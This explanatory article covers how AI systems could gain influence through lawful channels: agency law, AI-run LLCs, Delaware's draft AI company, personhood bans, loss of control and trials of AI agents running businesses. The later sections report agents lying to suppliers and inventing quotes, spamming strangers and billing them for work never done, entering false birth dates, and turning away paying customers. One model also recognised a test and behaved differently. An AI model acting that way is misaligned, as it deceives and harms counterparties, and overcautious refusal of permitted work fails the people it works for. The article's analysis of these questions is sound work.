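# Whether and how AI systems could gain influence through lawful economic and institutional channels

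## What counts as an AI system gaining influence lawfully?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can gain influence over an economy or an institution without anyone breaking a law. For example, a shop might let an AI system set its prices, or a ministry might come to rely on one for its briefings. People make these arrangements because they save money or work better than what came before. Researchers in law, philosophy and AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) ask what a long series of such arrangements could lead to, and whether people could still undo them if they wanted to.

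AI agents matter most for this question. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and acts in the world, for example by sending messages, spending money or running software, while a plain chatbot produces text and leaves any action to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes in its definition that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". It also reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into 2026.

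An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, which developed around human agents such as brokers and buyers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares that law with the way computer scientists use the same terms. A human agent may do what the principal has instructed, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands the job to require. For example, an agent told to send a document overnight for at most $100 may choose the courier, but an agent who spends $150 would probably owe the principal the other $50. Software can't be penalised in this way, and it can't consent to the relationship, as the law requires of an agent. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and a person or company has to bear any liability for what it does.

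A hypothetical wholesaler with twelve employees sells kitchen equipment to restaurants, and one woman owns all the shares. She subscribes to an AI agent from a software vendor, and for a year it advises her on prices and stock. She accepts nearly all its suggestions, so she then lets it set prices and place orders by itself. Later she gives it control of the firm's bank account so that it can pay suppliers on time. By the fifth year the buyer and the bookkeeper have retired, nobody has learned their work, and the firm cannot operate without the system.

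| Stage | Who decides | Who benefits | Who can revoke it | Law broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It advises | The owner | The owner; the vendor, through its fee | The owner, by ignoring the advice | No |
| It decides on prices and orders | The AI agent, within limits the owner set | The owner; perhaps also sellers with ties to the vendor | The owner, within days, while her staff still know the work | No |
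| It controls the bank account | The AI agent; the owner reads a monthly statement | As before | The owner, though past payments and some open deals still bind the firm | No |
| Nobody can replace it | The AI agent, in nearly everything | The owner, while profits last; the vendor, which can now raise its fee | The owner on paper; in practice only by closing for months | No |

The table includes sellers because of what Riedl and Desai call the loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

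### Four sources of influence

Influence is the ability to change what happens in an economy or institution, whether or not that ability is used. An AI system can get it from ownership, delegated authority, persuasion, and being hard to replace. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly holds that having power over other people requires only being able to control what they do. Such power need not harm them. A good basketball coach has a great deal of power over the team and uses it, with the players' consent, to make them better.

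The adviser persuades the wholesaler's owner from the first year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as changing someone's beliefs through communication, and includes rational argument, so honest and useful advice qualifies. An owner who follows nearly every suggestion has already let the adviser set most of her prices. The formal handover in the next stage therefore changes less than it seems to, though it does remove her chance to reject a price before it takes effect.

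The AI agent gains delegated authority when it is allowed to place orders, and more when it is given access to the bank account, but it doesn't own anything. To do so, it would need legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties such as owning property, making contracts and being sued. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are entities such as companies to which the law grants certain rights and duties. The wholesaler is a juridical person, and the money in the account belongs to it regardless of who or what decides how to spend it. A state could extend some form of personhood to AI systems. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes personhood as a bundle of obligations that can differ between types of entity, so a state could grant AI systems a limited form without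 giving them full human rights. Company law determines how close an AI system could come to owning or running a company without legal personhood.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide the ground differently. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and sort the power of all four into five kinds:

- economic: allocating or withholding resources
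- epistemic: controlling data and information systems
- narrative: shaping opinion and behaviour through communication
- authoritative: commanding on the strength of recognised legitimacy
- physical: applying or constraining force and movement

Delegated authority closely matches their authoritative power, since on their account an AI system gets all its legitimacy from the people and institutions that rely on it. Persuasion covers both epistemic and narrative power. Their economic power is broader than ownership, because the wholesaler's agent has plenty of it over suppliers even though it owns nothing. Physical power doesn't need a separate entry among the four sources, because an AI system that lawfully controls a robot or a power station does so on authority that someone gave it.

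The two schemes differ on whether being hard to replace is a kind of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call it "infrastructural embeddedness" and count it among the qualities that make a system an actor, not among the kinds of power. A system becomes embedded as procedures form around its outputs, staff learn to work with it, and other software comes to depend on it. Their choice has some merit, because something can be hard to replace without having influence. The pipes in an office wall are hard to replace but don't influence what the office does. But a system that already advises or decides gains extra leverage when people can't do without it, because they adjust their other decisions to keep it running. For example, the wholesaler's owner might turn down a good offer for her firm because the buyer uses different software.

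### Taking influence back

Influence is revocable if humans can take it back in practice, with consequences they would be willing to accept. The owner of the wholesaler can cancel her subscription on any day of the fifth year, but she will not, because the firm would have to close for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a similar bar when it describes the most severe losses of control as those where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

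According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), bank account holders should be able to end an AI agent's authority and keep the account. Ending that authority should cancel the agent's credentials and halt any pending automated actions, and each irreversible transfer should need separate confirmation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound, even after revoking that authority, to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but the court still held him bound to a trader who had no notice of it. An AI agent can deal with so many parties so quickly that ordinary notice cannot reach them all in time.

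Two British cases in *The Digital Gorilla* suggest that a government can abandon an algorithm more easily when it has an alternative. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. After a public outcry, it went back to assessments by teachers, who knew the pupils. The Department for Work and Pensions used a fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Criticism forced the department to pause parts of the system, but the underlying logic remained in the administration of welfare, where frontline staff relied on the algorithm's outputs.

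### Whose aims the influence serves

Discussions of AI and power often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

An AI system may use its influence to pursue aims that differ from those its developers or users intended, in which case it is misaligned. "Aims" here means a pattern in the system's behavior and doesn't imply consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The wholesaler's agent could go wrong in the same way if it was trained on data from firms where higher sales always meant higher profits. It might keep pursuing sales even when they no longer raised profits, using the firm's money and with every permission it needed.

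People may also gain influence by owning or controlling AI that does what they intend. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis from a careers advice organisation, points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces, whose members had to find the project at least acceptable. Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. A small group with an AI workforce would not need that acceptance. In the example, the vendor holds this power and could steer the orders of every wholesaler it serves.

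Institutions may also run on AI without anyone steering them. For example, a wholesaler's AI agent might buy from suppliers' agents and follow prices set by competitors' agents, until the owner can no longer explain why her warehouse holds what it does. This could happen even if every agent pursued only the goals it was given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, in which people could lose control step by step without a coordinated seizure of power.

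One way to tell these situations apart is to ask who could change the outcome by deciding differently. If the vendor could, the power belongs to the vendor. If the vendor issues a correction and the system works around it, the system is misaligned. If nobody would know what to correct, no one is in control of the institution. Real cases will be mixed. When a system keeps favoring one seller, for example, the owner can't tell by watching it whether the vendor has a hidden deal with that seller or the system is misaligned.

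AI systems gain influence in two of these cases, the misaligned system and the unsteered institution, because in both the people formally in charge stop determining what happens. Owners who grow powerful through obedient AI raise an older problem of power among humans, for which societies already have remedies such as competition law, taxes and elections. That problem affects the other two mainly because owners and vendors profit from handing authority to AI and so have reason to resist taking it back.

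None of the three situations is a catastrophe by definition. In discussing concentrated power, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It is fair to ask the same about the other two situations. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. That may be right, but it assumes that people can tell whether the AI is well aligned before they lose the means to change course.

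### What "lawful" covers

An AI system gains influence lawfully when its influence grows through acts that no applicable law forbids. The law plainly permits many of these acts, including everything the wholesaler's owner did, but others are acts that lawmakers never foresaw. In most legal systems, a private person may do whatever no law prohibits, so a gap in the rules amounts to permission. Officials generally need a legal power to act, so the legality of handing decisions to an AI system is less certain for a ministry than for a wholesaler.

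Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that what trained AI systems do by themselves is "a-legal", a term from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl for acts that the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. Veitch considers it pointless to apply legal norms to these systems because they are not legal persons and sanctions cannot influence what they do. Copying text and images from the internet to train them is not a-legal. The companies that do it say it is lawful and copyright holders say it is not, but both accept that the law has an answer.

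The horse example is less helpful than it looks, because courts can address a horse's owner and so have never needed to address the horse. Similarly, only the wholesaler, not its agent, can break a contract, and a supplier can sue the wholesaler if it does. Veitch's thesis is most plausible where courts can reach no owner, vendor or user. The article's closest case is AI agents that run on blockchains (shared ledgers with no single operator) and move money without a human's approval. For a firm like the wholesaler, the evidence supports no stronger description than "unforeseen".

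Veitch warns, more convincingly, that lawful power can still be unaccountable, and cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that a law may authorise someone to act quite arbitrarily.

Unlawful acts that go unpunished do not count as lawful accumulation. Suppose the wholesaler's agent left a third of the sales out of the firm's tax return and no inspector noticed. The firm would be richer and the agent would have more money to direct, but this would still be tax evasion. The remedy would be to enforce an existing rule, whereas lawful accumulation breaks no rule that could be enforced. Sometimes a court decides whether an act was lawful only long after it happened. If a court rules that some of the copying behind today's AI systems infringed copyright, then that copying was unlawful all along, and by the time of the ruling thousands of firms may depend on those systems.

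## Can an AI system own property or run a company under present law?

An AI system cannot own anything under present US law, because it is not a legal person. A company is a legal person, and its owners may let an AI system make nearly all of its decisions. The harder legal question is how many humans such a company must keep, if any.

Copyright law illustrates the basic rule. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a copyright in a picture and named an AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that the author must be human, reasoning in part that a copyright belongs to the author from the start, which presupposes an author who can own property. Chinese law is similar, according to an abstract by Junhai Liu of Renmin University's law school that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies*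 (2026). Liu writes that AI cannot be a shareholder or director, and that the company that deploys and benefits from it is by default responsible for what it does.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, tested the same principle. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable, rejected it, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The ruling does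 not bind other courts, but a different outcome would have been surprising.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two computer programs form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs. Someone who wants software to run a business therefore doesn't need a human to approve each deal.

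A company run by an AI system may still need a human on its board. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, and a British company must have at least one director who is. If the kitchen-equipment wholesaler were a Delaware corporation, its owner could follow her AI agent's advice on everything, but a human would still have to sit on the board and owe the company a director's duties. Within that limit, AI systems can already do a good deal of managing. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent decides on stock and prices and hires the staff.

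### A company with no members

US state laws allow more freedom in managing a limited liability company, or LLC, than a corporation. Like a corporation, an LLC is a legal person whose owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. But it doesn't need a board of directors, and its owners, known as members, can adopt an operating agreement that arranges the management almost however they like.

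Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that this freedom could put software in lasting control of a company. The argument appears in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), and the route runs as follows:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a particular AI system decides.
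3. The person withdraws, and the company carries on with no members.

The AI system never becomes a legal person. The company owns whatever property the founder put into it, the agreement requires the company to follow the system's decisions, and nobody owns the company. Few lawyers would dispute that a founder can set up the company and adopt such an agreement, at least while a member stays to answer for the arrangement. But that member can also rewrite the agreement or close the company, so the member's departure removes the person who could most easily take back control.

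That step depends on how the law treats an LLC with no members. Many states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement could override, because it was not on the model law's list of rules that an agreement may not change. A variant of the route avoids the rule by making two LLCs each other's only member, so that neither is ever without one.

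The idea reached a wider audience through *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) summarises the article as arguing that an AI system could already run a company in several states because their laws do not clearly prohibit it. The lack of a clear prohibition is enough for an LLC whose human owner has handed over the decisions, but it is a weaker basis for an LLC with no owner, because the founder needs courts to accept that the company still exists.

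Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubted that courts would let an LLC continue permanently without members. On this view, the 90-day grace period is meant to give an LLC time to find a new member after the last one has died or left. Delaware's LLC statute is even less favorable to Bayern's route, since it defines an LLC as having at least one member. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), took the opposite view of the law and found it alarming, arguing that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that states would be slow to stop this because they compete for company registrations.

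A memberless company would also have practical trouble. US banks usually have to identify a living person who controls a company before they open an account for it. If the company's lawyer ignored the AI system's instructions, no member could go to court to enforce the operating agreement. The company itself could sue only if another lawyer accepted the software's instructions as the company's own. Bayern's reading of the model law is a serious one, but the drafters of these statutes were not thinking about AI, and a legislature could settle the question by adding one sentence to the law.

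### Companies governed by blockchain software

Some legislatures have deliberately allowed software a role in company management to accommodate decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. These programs, called smart contracts, carry out transactions automatically when certain conditions are met. Members usually vote on changes with digital tokens.

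Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as an LLC. The original law let founders choose whether the members or an algorithm would manage the company, but allowed algorithmic management only if the smart contracts could still be updated. The Marshall Islands passed a similar act in 2022. Vermont, Tennessee and Utah also have laws for blockchain-based companies.

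None of these laws makes software a legal person or an owner. Most smart contracts are also much simpler than AI agents, since they apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. But a smart contract can take its instructions from an AI system, and an AI agent with the password to a digital wallet can cast the votes that go with the tokens in it. Other members may have no way to tell that an AI agent is voting. The agent would then have a say in the company without legally being a member, much as the wholesaler's agent controls a bank account that it doesn't own.

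### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so changes to its company law matter far outside the state. Officials there have proposed a new legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Quinn notes that having an AI manager distinguishes the proposal from the blockchain laws.

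No AIC exists, and no law yet allows one. Reports differ on this partly because a related measure did become law. In June 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a resolution that told the state's AI Commission, an advisory body, to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, meaning a supervised trial under relaxed rules. The governor signed it on 23 July 2025, so BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) lists it as law. The resolution's main sponsor spoke of "this new sandbox program" in the state's announcement on Delaware News, although the commission still had to draft the legislation. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported at the end of that year that a subcommittee was working towards a draft.

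The resulting draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and has no sponsor or bill number. A legislator on the subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that the General Assembly would not consider it until the following year. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced it as of 19 November 2026. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it would create a tax and fees.

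Under the draft, each AIC has exactly one member, which supplies its capital and receives its profits. The member picks the AI agent and may change the agent's training. It can also see all the company's records and can dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

These rules would prevent AICs from using Bayern's route. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot override this. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, so two of them could not own each other. But the member could be a Delaware corporation or LLC rather than a human, and during the trial it would have to be an organisation of some kind, because individuals could not apply. The organisation must name a human contact, but no human has to approve the agent's decisions.

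Under the draft, only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights, so the agent has less power in court than the draft's supporters have suggested. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could do almost anything a business does, including filing and defending lawsuits.

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part in the supervised trial. Its members would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee and appoint two other members. Applicants would have to swear that they are able to shut the AI agent down. They could ask for exemptions from particular state laws and licences, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse.

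Each trial may last up to 24 months, within a programme that ends after 30 months. An AIC can pursue any lawful business except banking. Before dealing with anyone, it must disclose that the trial is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it, and say where to complain. The draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals, so on a literal reading an AIC could trade only with companies and other organisations. The Secretary of State could suspend a trial and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming the state's interests.

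**Liability.** The AIC owes its own debts, and its member is generally not responsible for them. Suppose the wholesaler set up an AIC to buy stock, and the agent ordered far more ovens than the AIC could pay for. The oven maker could sue the AIC for whatever assets it had. If the wholesaler had not put in the required capital, the oven maker could also force the wholesaler to do so. The shield against claims under agency law applies only if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. The draft leaves the minimum amount to the Secretary of State, so it doesn't settle how much money would back an AIC's debts.

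Even a well-funded AIC would not protect a member that used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the offender should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

Many legal wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. A company could not easily escape a claim by arguing that nobody there had intended anything.

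Material that officials obtain from applicants and participants would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, though officials could share it with other government agencies, the State Auditor and grand juries. The public would get a final report within six months of the last trial, and perhaps interim reports before that. The draft falls well short of the sandbox that subcommittee chair Patrick Callahan had earlier described, which Government Technology reported would involve the public from the start. Outsiders could learn from public filings that an AIC existed, but they would have trouble checking how its agent had behaved. No one could appeal the committee's decisions to admit or remove participants.

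**Who is behind the plan.** Zeberkiewicz works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm in Wilmington. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law says, and that a registered company at least gives anyone harmed a defendant they can find. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay, who co-wrote the Science article, now runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership working out how industry will take part.

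Stan points out an obvious conflict of interest in that the official who would run the programme argued for it alongside the founder of a company building it. The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". These interests are a reason to make more of the trial's records public, though they don't make the draft's safeguards worthless.

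On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor requesting documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office replied that it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, separately criticised the liability shield as too generous and poorly justified. The draft's exceptions address part of that criticism, but an owner who funds an AIC properly and keeps it within its stated purpose could still collect profits from harmful decisions and leave the losses with whoever dealt with the AIC.

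### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would run and which could sign contracts and hold assets. Shareholders would be optional. A company without them would resemble Bayern's memberless LLC, except that a statute would explicitly allow it.

Even the bill's most autonomous company format, which is modelled on a DAO, would require humans. According to legal analyses cited in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter would therefore be more exposed at the start than the member of a Delaware AIC. But because the liability is for obligations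 at formation, it might not cover debts the company ran up years later, and there might be no shareholder to answer for them either.

The bill was before Argentina's Congress in early July 2026. Like the Delaware draft, it is a proposal and gives AI systems no powers today.

### Bans on AI personhood

Several US states have instead passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

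These laws prevent a judge or official from treating an AI system as an owner or a party to a contract. They don't obviously affect a company that follows an AI system's decisions, because the company is the legal person. An LLC in Idaho could adopt an operating agreement that bound it to act on an AI agent's advice, and the agent would not need to be a legal person. Utah passed an act that lets DAOs register as companies a year before it banned legal personhood for AI.

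A ban in one state also has limited effect on companies formed in another. US courts generally decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it was formed. If Delaware created AICs, an Idaho court could accept one as an ordinary out-of-state company without recognising any legal status for its AI agent. This could be disputed, because the Delaware draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to an AIC's manager. Even if an Idaho court refused to follow that definition, the company would still be a legal person.

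A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would forbid AI systems to own property or serve as directors, officers or managers of a company. That would rule out an AIC formed in Ohio. The ban would be much harder to apply to a company with a human manager who signs whatever the AI system produces, because the signatures don't show whether the manager agrees with the system or has stopped reading its advice. A high acceptance rate doesn't show this either, since the wholesaler's owner accepted nearly all her agent's suggestions in the first year, when she was still plainly in charge.

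The table sets out the position in the United States in December 2026, with neither the Delaware draft nor the Ohio bill in force.

| Act | In the AI system's own name | Through a company |
|---|---|---|
| Own money, land or shares | No | The company owns them; the AI system can decide how to use them |
| Make a contract | No | Yes, and the contract binds the company |
| Hire staff | No | Yes, with the company as the employer |
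| Bring or defend a lawsuit | No | The company is the party, and human lawyers appear for it |
| Direct an LLC's business | No legal office of its own | Yes, if the operating agreement adopts its decisions |
| Sit on the board of a Delaware corporation | Not at all | Not at all; it can only advise the human directors |
| Be entitled to the profits | Not at all | Not at all; they belong to the company or its owners |
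| Keep control after every human owner has left | Not at all | Doubtful; this is the disputed last step of Bayern's route |

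## Can AI systems make money in markets, and could they keep it?

An AI system that runs a company decides how the company uses its wealth, even though the AI owns none of that wealth. If many such companies prospered, AI systems could come to control a large share of an economy through ordinary trade. For that to happen, the companies would have to make a profit, keep it instead of paying it out to their owners, and find new investments as profitable as the old ones. They would also have to grow faster than the rest of the economy for a long time.

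A simple formula gives the time. Let r be the yearly return on AI-controlled wealth, all of it reinvested, and let g be the growth rate of all other wealth. If the ratio of AI-controlled to other wealth is R₀ today, then after t years it is

R(t) = R₀ × e^((r − g)t)

so only the gap between the two rates matters. Suppose AI systems control one millionth of all wealth, or about $500 million if the world's households own roughly $500 trillion. They control half when the ratio reaches one, which means that it has to grow about a millionfold. Since e^13.8 is about a million, the time in years is 13.8 divided by the gap.

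| Gap between r and g | Years from one millionth of all wealth to half |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 691 |
| 5 percentage points | 276 |
| 20 percentage points | 69 |
| 100 percentage points | 14 |

The rates compound continuously, so a gap of 100 percentage points means AI-controlled wealth grows about 2.7-fold each year relative to everything else. Even a 20-point gap would be extraordinary. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which has one of the best long-run records in investing, beat the US stock market by about ten points a year over six decades.

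### Running a small shop

In early 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude looked for products online, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claude knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

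The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist.

A second phase used newer Claude models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less helpful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and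 tripled the number of refunds. People still had to stock the shelves and get the agents out of trouble. For example, both agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said of the office shop, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Fortune, 2026). Petersson has an interest in saying so, and an office shop is in some ways an easy business, because its customers work in the building and many enjoyed the novelty. Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop, is a harder test. Its AI manager started with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease, and the shop owes rent regardless of its sales.

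Simulations can compare many models over a longer period. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

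Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the scores as of September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol made $14,428. Progress had been fast. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's AI company, finished with $35, less than it started with, while the later Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best model's average was about a quarter of that.

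A newer model does not always score higher. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November. The model recognised the simulation and remembered details of the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a test. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. A low score may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model would run a business it believed was real.

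Another weakness of the high scores is that some of the money came from lying. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run it invented a quote, which the supplier matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Lies of this kind could amount to misrepresentation or fraud in a real market, and profits from them would not count as lawful accumulation.

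### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) described a trial in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none of them had earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

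Andon Labs began a more careful trial on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They had 77 hours to make as much profit as they could. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Loss of each of its five businesses | Average loss | Sales |
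|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

In the trial described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website and an email address, and the model in charge could create further agents to help it. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the spam and false invoices of the earlier trial. The businesses had to offer easy refunds and deliver orders within 24 hours. The models were also not allowed to sell anything that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

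Fable sold reports that builders need to show that a house meets energy rules, and funeral programmes printed at a day's notice. Its other sales came from a Santa Claus business and a translation service. Faisal puts Fable's revenue at $698, out of $826 for all 15 businesses.

Every sale came through Google advertisements, which cost more than the sales brought in. In the clearest case, the funeral business made two sales totaling $338 but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840, or $420 to win and fill each $169 order. Fable's five businesses together spent about $1,710 and earned back about 41% of it.

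The five businesses were closer to breaking even than their losses suggest. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by humans. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses together would have lost about $70, not counting the cost of filling the extra orders. A better sales page or better targeting might raise the rate that much, and models have made larger gains within a few months on the simulated vending machine. Andon Labs concludes that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

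Astra came first without selling anything. According to Faisal, it spent only about $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was still correct under the scoring, because a model that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. On whether AI systems could build up wealth, Fable's 11 sales are better evidence than Astra's rank, because a company that sells nothing can't grow.

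The models also responded differently when websites designed for human customers asked them to accept terms of service and enter a date of birth. Astra refused to accept terms on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that was supposed to run without any. Fable would not enter a false date of birth, but Neon did so twice, and it also promised customers things it did not yet have. Neon therefore needed the least help, and a developer who trained models only for independence might get more of this behaviour. Businesses and governments could remove these obstacles by creating a proper way for AI agents to identify themselves, or keep them as an easy way to limit what agents can do alone.

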